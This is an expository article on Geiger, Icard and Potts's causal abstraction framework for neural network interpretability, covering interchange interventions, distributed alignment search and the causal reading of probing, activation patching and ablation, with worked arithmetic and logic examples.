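# The Pr(Ai)²R Group's causal abstraction framework for neural network interpretability

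## The problem, its philosophical roots and the basic test

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a readable algorithm is a true simplified description of what happens inside a neural network. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and co-authors developed it, first at Stanford University and later at the Pr(Ai)²R Group, which Geiger leads. The theory's central tool is an experiment called the interchange intervention. A researcher runs a network on one input, replaces some of its internal values with those it computes on a second input, and checks whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts.

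Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), all four at Stanford, presented the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* and tried it on the language model BERT. A longer theoretical preprint, *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, January 2023), extended the theory to algorithms with several intermediate variables and to imperfect matches. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the revised version in May 2025 as *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), with eleven authors instead of three. By then Geiger and three of the co-authors gave their affiliation as the Pr(Ai)²R Group (short for Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $737,000 over two years for the group to do interpretability research, write open course materials and run a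 mentorship programme. Geiger's website describes the aim as theoretical foundations that lead to better methods for understanding and controlling AI.

Geiger has since moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures* includes a lecture on causal abstraction that Geiger gave in autumn 2025. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) lists Geiger at Goodfire and Icard at Stanford. Geiger's undated website still mentions the group, so it is unclear whether the group continues without its founder or has wound down.

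### The problem

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Each neuron outputs a number, its activation, which depends on the activations of earlier neurons and on weights, numbers that are learned in training and then fixed. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and record every activation, and so has a complete causal account of any output. In that sense, as Geiger and colleagues remark in the 2023 preprint, the so-called black box is easy to explain. But no person can follow that account. A network that adds three digits might have thousands of neurons, and someone who studied their activations for 1 + 2 + 3 could still not say whether the network adds the first two numbers first, adds the last two first, or has memorised the answers to all thousand possible inputs.

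Readable explanations, by contrast, are easy to produce but hard to trust. "It adds the first two numbers, then the third" fits every correct answer the network gives, but so do the rival accounts. The preprint's term for an explanation with no tie to the known details is a "just-so" story. Such a story lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches how the model actually produces its outputs. Asking people whether they find an explanation convincing does not measure faithfulness, since they may be convinced only because it resembles how they would do the sum themselves.

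### Levels of analysis and interventions

The idea that an algorithm is worth explaining separately from the hardware that runs it owes much to the vision scientist David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of the book *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that one must understand an information-processing device at three levels, using a cash register as an example. The top level is what the register computes and why. It adds, because only addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill, such as that the order of the goods should not change the total. The second level is the representation and algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and the rule of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The third is the hardware. A child doing sums may use the same algorithm as the register, while two registers that always give the same total may use different ones. The algorithm is therefore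 a further fact about a device, one that is not obvious from its outputs or its wiring diagram. Marr also wanted descriptions at different levels to be consistent with each other, as the temperature of a gas is consistent with the motions of its particles.

Testing for consistency requires knowing what it means for one part of a device to depend on another. The theory takes its answer from interventionism, an account of causation that the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in detail. Roughly, C causes E if changing C in the right way would change E. Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation and Manipulability*, uses the example of a barometer. Its reading predicts storms, but moving the needle by hand doesn't cause one, because air pressure drives both the reading and the storm. The change to C must be "surgical", meaning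 that it sets C directly, cuts C off from its usual causes, and affects E only through C. A drug trial breaks the last condition if being given pills makes patients better whatever the pills contain. In Pearl's algebraic version, intervening on a variable means replacing the equation that determines it with a constant and leaving all the other equations alone.

The same entry shows why correlations cannot establish causal structure. Suppose Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V, where U and V stand for outside influences. Substituting the first equation into the second removes Y and gives Z = (b + ac)X + (cU + V). Both versions fit every observation of X, Y and Z equally well. Their predictions differ only when someone sets Y directly, which changes Z in the original version (if c is not zero) but not in the rewritten one. The claim that a network computes some intermediate quantity on the way to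 its answer is likewise a claim about what would happen to the answer if that quantity took another value, and watching the network run normally may never settle it.

### Earlier theories of causal abstraction

Pearl's equations take their variables as given, but with a million pixels or neurons, someone first has to construct variables worth reasoning about. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, addressed this problem for images. In their example, a hidden factor adds vertical bars to an image and separately makes a behaviour more likely, while seeing a horizontal bar itself makes the behaviour more likely. Both kinds of bar predict the behaviour, but adding a bar to the image changes the behaviour's probability only if the bar is horizontal. They therefore group together images that give the behaviour the same probability when presented. Chalupka, Perona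 and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, grouped effects in the same way and defined the coarsest description of a system that keeps all its causal information. When they simulated 100 neurons being shown images, the procedure correctly excluded a conspicuous rhythm in half the neurons because the images did not influence it.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when two given models describe the same system. They attributed contradictory findings about total cholesterol's effect on heart disease to the total combining LDL, which raises the risk, with HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the risk, so "set total cholesterol to this level" has no definite consequence. To exclude such variables, they defined an exact transformation, which consists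 of one map from low-level states to high-level states and another from low-level interventions to high-level interventions. Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result upwards must give the same probabilities as translating the intervention upwards and carrying it out in the simple model.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, kept this comparison of two routes but thought the definition was too permissive. Because it compares probabilities, a convenient choice of distribution can hide a real difference between the models. The map between interventions can also be chosen freely, which can hide differences in the interventions allowed at each level. Whether a simpler model works depends on which interventions are allowed. Suppose 99 voters fall into three blocs of 33, whose members respond alike to two advertisements, and a simpler model replaces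 the individual votes with bloc totals. This works if the only interventions are on the advertisements, but forcing voter number 3 to vote yes has no obvious counterpart among the totals. Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition in stages, ending with constructive abstraction, in which the low-level variables divide into separate groups and each group corresponds to one high-level variable. Geiger and colleagues adopted this notion for neural networks.

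### A network as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables. Input variables get their values from outside the model, and every other variable has a mechanism, a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its mechanism, and lets the rest of the model run. A neural network has this form. Its variables are its inputs and activations, and a typical neuron's mechanism takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and applies a fixed function to it. To intervene, a researcher pauses the computation, overwrites some activations and then runs the later layers.

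Few objects of study are as easy to experiment on as neural networks. Neuroscientists can record from only a small share of a brain's cells at once, and an economist cannot run last year again with one price changed. Networks, as Geiger and colleagues put it in 2021, are "completely closed and controlled systems". Overwriting an activation meets the surgical standard by construction, because the new value does not depend on the neuron's usual causes and can affect the output only through the neurons that take it as input. This removes the usual obstacles to causal inference, but researchers still have to think up a good simple model and find where in the network its variables might be.

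The simple model is a causal model too, with the steps of the algorithm as its variables. In a talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger (2023) started from the fact that network and algorithm are both causal models, so a researcher can intervene on both and compare the results. The researcher must also choose what values to put in. Setting activations to zero or adding noise to them may produce numbers that do not correspond to any value of the algorithm's variable, in which case the algorithm gives no prediction. An interchange intervention avoids this by using values that the network itself produces. The researcher runs a model on a base input while fixing some internal variables to the values they take on a source input.

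### The addition example

Geiger and colleagues introduced the test with a network that receives three integers from 0 to 9, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two and then adds the third. As a causal model, this algorithm has two intermediate variables, S₁ = x + y and w = z, and outputs S₁ + w. Comparing the model with the network also requires an alignment, which specifies which parts of the network correspond to which variable. For example, S₁ might correspond to the activations at a location L₁, and w to those at L₂. In a real experiment, the researcher doesn't know these locations in advance and searches through many candidates.

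Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). On the base, the algorithm computes S₁ = 3 and outputs 3 + 3 = 6. On the source, it computes S₁ = 9. If the algorithm runs on the base again with S₁ fixed at 9, w is still 3, so the output becomes 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

The network has to do the same. The researcher runs it on (4, 5, 6) and saves the activations at L₁, then runs it on (1, 2, 3), replacing the activations at L₁ with the saved ones. If L₁ carries x + y, and the later layers use it as the algorithm uses S₁, the output is 12. An output of 6 would mean that the swap had no effect, and 15 would mean that it carried over all three source numbers instead of only the sum of the first two.

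A result of 12 is encouraging, but it proves rather little. Each number in this source is larger than its counterpart in the base by 3, so a location that carried y + z would produce 12 as well (1 + 5 + 6), and so would one that carried x + z. Changing the source to (4, 7, 9) separates the candidates:

| What L₁ carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
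| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

For this reason the requirement covers all pairs of inputs. For every base (x, y, z) and every source (x′, y′, z′), the network's output after the swap must equal x′ + y′ + z. With ten possible values for each number, there are a thousand inputs and so a million ordered pairs. When base and source are identical, the equation tests only whether the network adds correctly. For a given base, sources that differ only in z′ must all give the same output. The activations at L₁ may well correlate with the source's third number, but that correlation must not affect the output. Sources such as (4, 5, 6) and (2, 7, 6) may produce different activations at L₁, but these must have the same effect because S₁ is 9 in both cases. Together, the sources cover every possible value of S₁,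 from 0 to 18. If the equation holds for every pair, every intervention on S₁ has an equivalent at L₁. The same must be true of w and L₂, where swapping in the activations from (4, 5, 6) should change the base output to 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. If both requirements hold for all pairs, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

Outside toy cases the match is seldom perfect, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Some of these matches can be coincidences, like the three 12s above. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to evaluate formulas of the form "(A and B) or C", and found a location that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The successes came mostly from inputs on which "A and B" was false. On those inputs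 the answer is just C, so a location that tracked only C could appear to hold the answer.

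## When an algorithm counts as an abstraction of a network

The swaps in the addition example are instances of a more general condition, the exact transformation of Rubenstein and colleagues. In the 2025 journal paper, Geiger and colleagues restated it for models without randomness, such as trained networks. Let τ be the map from complete states of a low-level model L to complete states of a high-level model H, and ω the map from interventions on L to interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention I to which ω applies,

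τ(Solve(L_I)) = Solve(H_ω(I))

L_I is the low-level model under the intervention I, and Solve returns the values of all the variables when the model runs. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm under it.

Every intervention on H needs at least one counterpart in L, since otherwise some of H's predictions could not be tested by experiments on L. The map ω must also preserve order, so if one intervention extends another, its translation must extend the other's translation. In an example from Rubenstein and colleagues, a room has two light bulbs, and removing both extends the intervention of removing one. Exact transformations can be chained. If assembly code is an exact transformation of a computer's circuits, and a program is an exact transformation of the assembly code, then the program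 is also an exact transformation of the circuits.

### Alignment and constructive abstraction

So far, τ could compute a single variable of the algorithm from the whole network. Constructive abstraction rules this out by giving each high-level variable X its own group of low-level variables. A full alignment specifies these groups, a further group for low-level variables that correspond to no high-level variable, and a map for each X from the values of its group to the values of X. Together these maps determine τ and ω, and H is a constructive abstraction of L under the alignment if the equation above holds for them. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stricter version that compares the two models' individual mechanisms as well as the results of interventions.

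The maps for inputs and outputs are usually obvious. For an intermediate variable X, the researcher runs the network on an input, records the activations of X's group, and assigns them X's value when the algorithm runs on the same input. Activations that never occur get no value, so the definition doesn't cover them. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values of X, no such map exists, and the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

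### A worked example: hierarchical equality

The main example in the 2025 paper is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, each shape a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct output is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if only one does. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, which record whether each pair matches, and it outputs whether their values are equal.

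Take (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) as the base input and (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle) as the source input. The algorithm outputs False on both, but replacing either verdict in the base run with the one from the source run changes the output to True:

| Run of the algorithm | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | True | False | False |
| Source | False | True | False |
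| Base with the source's first verdict | False | False | True |
| Base with the source's second verdict | True | True | True |

Geiger and colleagues designed a network by hand to match this algorithm. It represents each shape by two numbers, such as (0.012, −0.301) for a pentagon. Four neurons in the first hidden layer hold the differences between the first two shapes, and four others do the same for the last two. Call the total difference within the first pair d₁ and within the second pair d₂. The later layers compute

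|d₁ − d₂| − (1 − ε)(d₁ + d₂)

where ε is a small positive number. The result is positive when exactly one of the pairs matches, which stands for False, and zero or negative otherwise. On the base input, d₁ is 0 and d₂ is about 1.62, so the result is 1.62ε, and the answer is False. The source's first pair has a difference of about 1.58. Swapping in the activations of the first four neurons makes d₁ 1.58, the result falls to roughly −3.2, and the answer becomes True, as in the algorithm.

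A single success proves little, as the addition example showed. Three shapes in four positions give 81 inputs, so each verdict has 81², or 6,561, combinations of a base and a source. Replacing both verdicts at once, each from its own source, adds 81³, or 531,441, combinations. Geiger and colleagues checked all of these by computer and found that the algorithm and the network always agreed.

### Three operations

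Any alignment is a combination of three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. In the equality network, the researcher drops the second hidden layer, which corresponds to nothing in the algorithm. The researcher then merges the four neurons for the first pair into one variable and the four for the second pair into another. Each merged variable has seven possible values, one for a match and one for each ordered pair of different shapes. Merging the six mismatch values into one leaves two values, True and False.

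Merging values can improve an explanation by removing detail, as an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo shows. A bird has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, because this suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one. "Red" has the right level of detail because it groups together exactly the shades that have the same effect. Similarly, it makes no difference to the equality network whether a mismatched pair is a square and a pentagon or a triangle and a square.

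Merging values with different effects breaks the abstraction, as an example in the 2025 paper accidentally shows. The example is a small network that computes the larger of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, as half of their sum plus half of their difference. The paper's simplified model merges all values of the difference into one bit, which records only which number is larger. Suppose the base input is (7, 4) and the source input is (2, 10). Swapping in the source's difference of 8 makes the network output (11 + 8)/2 = 9.5, but the simplified model outputs 4, because its bit records only that the second number is larger. The simplified model therefore matches the network's output in ordinary runs but fails the paper's own definition of a constructive abstraction.

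### Measuring an imperfect match

An exact transformation either holds or fails. Approximate abstraction replaces this yes-or-no verdict with a number, which depends on three choices:

- a similarity measure, which compares the network's translated state with the algorithm's state;
- a probability distribution over interventions, which determines how much each one counts;
- a summary statistic, such as the average or the worst case, which turns all the comparisons into one number.

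The choices can matter a great deal. For example, suppose one model adds two whole numbers, and a simpler one rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding them. For 17 + 25, the detailed model gives 42, which rounds down to 40, but the simpler model gives 10 + 20 = 30. The error is 10 whenever the final digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of their 100 combinations, and 0 otherwise. If all combinations are equally likely, the average error is 4.5, but the worst-case error is 10.

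Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a special case of approximate abstraction. The similarity measure is 1 if the network and the algorithm give the same output and 0 otherwise, the distribution is over interchange interventions, and the statistic is the average. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy.

Whether a score is good depends on the distribution. Suppose someone tests the first verdict in the equality task at a location that has no effect on the output. The location still passes whenever the base and the source have the same first verdict. Since a third of all pairs of shapes match, this happens in 5/9 of the 6,561 combinations, so the location scores 56%.

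### Concepts that share neurons

Constructive abstraction gives every high-level variable neurons of its own, but researchers have argued since the 1980s that networks need not work this way. One neuron may help to represent several concepts, and one concept may involve many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrated the problem with a network of two hidden neurons. Its inputs p and q are each 0 or 1, and it should output True only if both are 1. The neurons' activations are

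h₁ = p cos 20° − q sin 20°
h₂ = p sin 20° + q cos 20°

and the network outputs True if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. It gets all four inputs right. The point (h₁, h₂) is the point (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron carries a mixture of both inputs.

The natural algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, then checks whether both are 1. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), taking p from the source makes both variables 1, so the algorithm outputs True. In the network, the base gives h₁ = −0.34 and h₂ = 0.94, and the source gives h₁ = 0.60. Replacing the base's h₁ with the source's gives a total of 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs False. Replacing h₂ instead also yields False, so neither neuron corresponds to p.

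Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees solves the problem. In the new coordinates the base is (0, 1) again, and the first coordinate is exactly p. Replacing it with the source's value gives (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28. Their total is 1.88, and the network outputs True.

In terms of the original neurons, this swap added 0.94 to h₁ and 0.34 to h₂. An ordinary intervention cannot do that, because it fixes a neuron at a constant and so erases any information the neuron carried about q. Geiger and colleagues therefore introduced a broader kind of intervention, called an interventional, which replaces a variable's mechanism with a new one that may use the old. For example, an interventional can add 0.94 to the value h₁ would otherwise have had. An ordinary intervention is the special case in which the new mechanism is a constant.

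This alone allows far too much, since any change to a model would count. The 2025 paper therefore defines an intervention algebra as a set of interventionals that behave like ordinary interventions on some set of variables. Two properties characterise such a set: interventions on different variables have the same result in either order, and when two interventions target the same variable, only the later one takes effect.

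Setting individual digits of a number meets both conditions. If the number is 347, setting the tens digit to 9 and the units digit to 0 gives 390 in either order. Setting the tens digit to 9 and then to 2 gives 327, the same as setting it to 2 directly. Each digit thus behaves like a separate variable, even though the model stores only one number. Flipping a bit does not qualify, because a second flip restores the original value, whereas repeating an intervention should have no further effect.

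### Translating the network

Rotation is an example of a bijective translation, an invertible redescription of a model in new variables. If F is the rule that computes the old variables, the rule for the new ones is

F′(v) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v)))

The translated model converts the new values back into the old variables, applies the old rule, and translates the result forward. Fixing one of the new variables corresponds to an interventional on the old ones, and these interventionals form an intervention algebra. Geiger and colleagues proved that the translated model is always an exact transformation of the original. The translation loses no information, because the two models describe the same system in different coordinates. A researcher can therefore translate a network first and then look for a constructive abstraction of the result.

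A translation can also reveal quantities that no single part of a system represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a circuit for hierarchical equality with binary inputs. One component computes whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No component represents whether the second pair matches, but an invertible change of variables recovers this value, because it is True exactly when the first component's output and the final answer agree. The translated circuit is the familiar algorithm that computes whether each pair matches.

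Many researchers expect rotations to be enough for the translation, because they think that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space (the linear representation hypothesis). Geiger and colleagues did not want to build this assumption into the theory. They point to simple recurrent networks with "onion" representations, in which the relevant features are not linearly accessible. But if any invertible function is allowed, nearly any network can match nearly any algorithm, so a match means little unless researchers limit which functions they allow.

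### Distributed alignment search

In the two-neuron network, the right rotation was known in advance. For a trained network, someone has to find it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it from examples:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of rotated dimensions to give each of the algorithm's variables.
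2. The algorithm supplies the training data. Each example consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, the variables to replace, and the output that the algorithm gives after the replacement.
3. The network runs on the base and the sources. The current rotation, which starts out random, turns the activations at the chosen layer into new coordinates.
4. The dimensions assigned to the chosen variables take their values from the sources, and all others keep their values from the base. The inverse rotation turns the result back into ordinary activations, and the remaining layers run.
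5. Gradient descent, the method that also trains networks, adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. After many rounds, the researcher measures the IIA.

The first test used small networks that had learned hierarchical equality perfectly. In one with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for the two verdicts in the first hidden layer, where guessing would score about 0.5. A search through groups of neighbouring neurons reached 0.60, and the unrotated alignment closest to the learned one reached 0.73. These figures are the best of three runs on the training data, and the search covered only a few dozen groups. Trying every group of neurons in a layer of 32 would have taken about 19 years by the paper's estimate, while DAS took just over eight minutes.

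DAS failed to align the network with an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first shape; the IIA stayed near 0.5. The researchers also applied a second rotation within the dimensions that held the first verdict, to test whether those dimensions merely stored the shapes. It did not find the shapes there, which suggests that the network represents the match itself. In a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a second rotation split that representation almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. A perfect score for a relation can therefore come from a location that stores the related items.

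DAS searches only the layer it is given. *PLOT*, a May 2026 paper, notes that locating a variable can mean fitting alignments at many sites, and proposes matching variables to candidate sites jointly.

### An application: adding months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS to study how Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They looked for three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. If the base is "two months after April" and the source is "six months after October", replacing the base's starting month with the source's should produce December, two months after October.

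At the last position in the prompt, just before a block of neurons in layer 18, they could isolate the starting month and the number to add, each with an IIA above 95%. Immediately after that block, the IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, while the IIA for the answer reached 100%. Eight dimensions were enough to isolate each variable. The same pattern appeared for weekdays and hours, which suggests that the block combines the two inputs into an answer.

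These scores show where the model combines the inputs, but not how. To find the month six months after August, it might count around a circle of twelve months, or it might compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 into February. Both algorithms contain a starting month, a number to add and an answer, so the scores can't tell them apart. The researchers therefore swapped activations between tasks, using the dimensions that DAS had found for the answers. When they put activations from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14, not 2. Across such swaps, it gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large. Even when the activations came from month questions that the model got wrong, the swap produced the correct sum 63% of the time. These results favour the second algorithm, but the researchers studied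 only one model and did not work out how it turns 14 into February.

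## Probing, activation patching and circuit analysis in causal terms

Most interpretability researchers train classifiers on activations, switch off parts of the network, or add a vector somewhere and see what changes, without starting from an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to work out what researchers can establish with each method.

### Probing

To build a probe, a researcher records the activations at one location in a network and trains a classifier to read some property of the input from them, for instance whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property. But the network may not use that information, as Geiger and colleagues showed in 2021 by constructing a tiny network that doesn't.

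The network adds three digits, x, y and z. It has three hidden neurons, which compute x + y, x + y + z and z, and the output copies the middle one. A probe can read x + y off the first neuron and z off the third without a single error, because the activations simply are those numbers. They are also the two intermediate values of the algorithm in the earlier addition example. But swapping them has no effect, as the same base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6) show:

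| Neuron | Activation on the base | Activation on the source | Output after the swap | Output the algorithm predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 3 | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| z | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Across all one million pairs of inputs, the first neuron passes only in the 6.7% where base and source have the same x + y. A neuron can therefore have a probe accuracy of 100% and an IIA of 6.7%.

This network is contrived, but real networks can have the same problem. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that activations may hold information left over from earlier processing that later layers never read. A probe may also detect something correlated with the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech, and a powerful enough probe can succeed by fitting noise. They do not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability,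 and they recommend intervening on the directions that a probe finds.

In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers split a model's activations into many separate features and compared the features that a probe weighted most heavily with those that the model's behaviour was most sensitive to. The two sets overlapped only weakly, and direct interventions confirmed that the difference mattered for behaviour. A smaller set of shared features influenced both the probe and the model, so a probe can still be a reasonable way to find candidates for an intervention.

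### The MQNLI experiment

Geiger and colleagues needed a task for their main experiment in 2021 that was hard for a network but had a known algorithm, so they chose MQNLI, a collection of artificial sentence pairs with several quantifiers. The model must judge whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". Less obviously, "not every sad baker fairly admits not every odd idea" entails "some baker does not admit no idea".

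A program had labelled the sentence pairs by working up a tree, first comparing matching words, then combining the results into relations between matching phrases, and so on up to the whole sentences. In the last example, one intermediate result is that the object noun phrase "odd idea" implies "idea".

In the hardest version of the task, the training set contains only the minimum that a simple symbolic model would need to solve the rest. BERT reached 88.50% accuracy on the test set. A BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads sentences word by word in both directions, reached 99.42% on the training set but only 46.32% on the test set. BERT also beat a specialised network whose structure followed the tree, which had scored 80.21%.

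BERT may have succeeded because it learned something like the tree. To test this, the researchers simplified the algorithm to keep one intermediate variable, such as the relation between the object noun phrases, and searched for a location in BERT that matched it. For each candidate location, they took 1,000 examples and ran an interchange intervention on each of the million ordered pairs.

They then looked for the largest set of inputs on which the algorithm held. The inputs can be drawn as points, with a line between two points if the swap gives the predicted output in both directions. A set in which every point is connected to every other is called a clique, and within a clique the simplified algorithm is an abstraction of the network. But a location that has no effect on the output would also produce large cliques, made up of inputs between which no swap should change the output. They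 therefore counted a clique only if it contained at least one swap that should change the output.

By this measure, BERT had learned parts of the tree, while the BiLSTM showed no such structure. Probes detected the relation between the object noun phrases almost everywhere in BERT, but interventions found only a few places where it played its role in the algorithm.

The result has two limitations. First, the abstraction held on only some of the inputs, and the researchers identified those inputs from the outcomes of the swaps, so a clique alone does not show which new inputs the explanation covers. Second, they had trained both networks to predict the relation between each pair of matching phrases, as well as between whole sentences. BERT therefore had help learning the intermediate steps, although the BiLSTM had the same help and failed.

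### Activation patching and mediation

Researchers use "activation patching" for several operations. Often it means an interchange intervention, but some also use it for setting activations to zero or transforming them in arbitrary ways. In an earlier version of their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues proposed treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. In the published version, they use "activation patch" for any intervention on a network's hidden vectors and reserve "interchange intervention" for the specific operation, which can also be performed on algorithms.

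Many patching studies use causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics that asks how much of a cause's effect passes through some intermediate variable. Suppose the input changes from x to x′, and let Z be a component of the network. Then:

- the total effect is the output on x′ minus the output on x;
- the indirect effect is the output on x with Z fixed to its value on x′, minus the output on x;
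- the direct effect is the output on x′ with Z fixed to its value on x, minus the output on x.

In the earlier addition network, where L₁ carries x + y, changing the input from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6) raises the output from 6 to 15, a total effect of 9. Keeping the original input but setting L₁ to its new value, 9, raises the output to 12, so the indirect effect through L₁ is 6. Changing the input but holding L₁ at its original value, 3, raises the output to 9, so the direct effect is 3. If the indirect effect through Z equals the total effect for every pair of inputs, Z is a complete mediator. The high-level model is then the chain input → Z → output, with no arrow that bypasses Z.

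A researcher gets this chain from the network by dropping some neurons and merging others, without merging any values. The values of Z are still raw activations, so the analysis shows where the effect passes but not what Z represents. In a network whose connections never skip a layer, any entire hidden layer is a complete mediator, whatever the network computes.

The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect, as they did in 6 + 3 = 9. In the earlier example from the hierarchical equality task, the base and the source both gave False, so the total effect is 0, counting True as 1 and False as 0. But replacing only the first verdict changed the answer to True, so the indirect effect is 1, and the direct effect is also 1. They don't sum to the total because the effect of one verdict depends on the other. This can also hide an effect in an average. If the second pair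 matches in half of a data set, changing the first verdict from True to False lowers the output on that half and raises it on the other, so the average effect is zero even though the change alters the output on every input.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that this cancellation happens in practice. They used mediation theory to derive the quantity that activation patching estimates, and found that it mixes a component's own effect with its interactions with other components. As a result, some components in a well-known GPT-2 circuit looked unimportant, and others looked more important than they were. IIA avoids the cancellation because it compares the network's output with a prediction for each pair of inputs separately, but it needs an algorithm to supply the predictions.

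Path patching tests a connection between components instead of a component. Suppose neuron a affects neuron r both directly and through a third neuron f, with f = 2a, r = a + f, and output r + a. If a is 1 on the base and 5 on the source, the base output is 4 and the source output is 20. To isolate the direct connection from a to r, a researcher does two runs:

1. Set a to 5 but freeze f at its base value of 2, which gives r = 7.
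2. Run the base again with r fixed at 7 and everything else left alone, which gives 7 + 1 = 8.

The direct connection from a to r therefore accounts for 4 of the total change of 16. Geiger and colleagues describe this as a recursive interchange intervention, because the value that goes into the second run comes from an intervention in the first.

### Ablation, concept erasure and circuits

Neuroscientists learn about a brain region by studying what people can no longer do after damage to it. Researchers can study a network component in a similar way, through ablation. They replace the component's activations with zeros, their average over many inputs, noise, or values from an unrelated input, and check what the network can no longer do.

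Geiger and colleagues represent ablation with a high-level model of three variables: the input, a switch, and the output, which depends on both. The switch is 0 when the component targeted for ablation has the value that the input would normally give it, and 1 otherwise. The high-level model gives the network's usual output when the switch is 0, and the output the researcher expects after ablation when it is 1.

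Concept erasure aims to remove one concept and leave the rest intact. If the concept is "dog", captions for pictures of dogs should become wrong and all other captions should stay the same. In circuit analysis, the researcher claims that a small set of connections is enough for some behaviour. The switch then cuts every connection outside the circuit, and the high-level model predicts that the behaviour survives. It makes no prediction about other inputs, since the claim covers only that behaviour.

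None of these models has a variable for the concept itself, so ablation can show that a component matters, but not what it encodes or how the network uses it. Setting L₁ to zero makes most of the addition network's answers wrong whether L₁ encodes x + y, x + z or y + z. Replacing L₁'s activations with those from the input (4, 7, 9), as in the earlier table, distinguishes the three cases.

### Learned features and steering

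Other methods look for better units than single neurons. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns a vector of activations into a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once. The decoder turns the features back into activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activating many features. If the reconstruction were perfect, the encoder and decoder would together form a bijective translation of the network. In practice some error always remains, so the features describe a slightly different network from the one under study.

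A linear probe also provides a translation. Its weights pick out directions in activation space, and a researcher can rotate the coordinates to separate these directions from those that don't affect the probe's output. An interchange intervention on the probe's directions then tests whether the network uses the information the probe found. Unlike DAS, which learns its rotation from interventions, a probe learns its directions from correlations.

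Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations while it runs, for example to make its replies more cheerful. A researcher who finds a variable by interchange intervention can also control it, but being able to steer a model through a component doesn't show that the model normally uses that component to compute its answers. Suppose a neuron is 0 on every input and the network adds its value to the output. Setting the neuron to 5 raises every output by 5, so it works well for steering. But an interchange intervention on it never changes the output, because the neuron has the same value on the source input as on the base input.

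### What the common language adds

For ablation, the causal description is partly just a new vocabulary. The high-level model's rule for its output contains the network's entire input–output behaviour, so the model is hardly a simplification. Calling it an exact transformation of the network only restates that the ablation did the expected damage.

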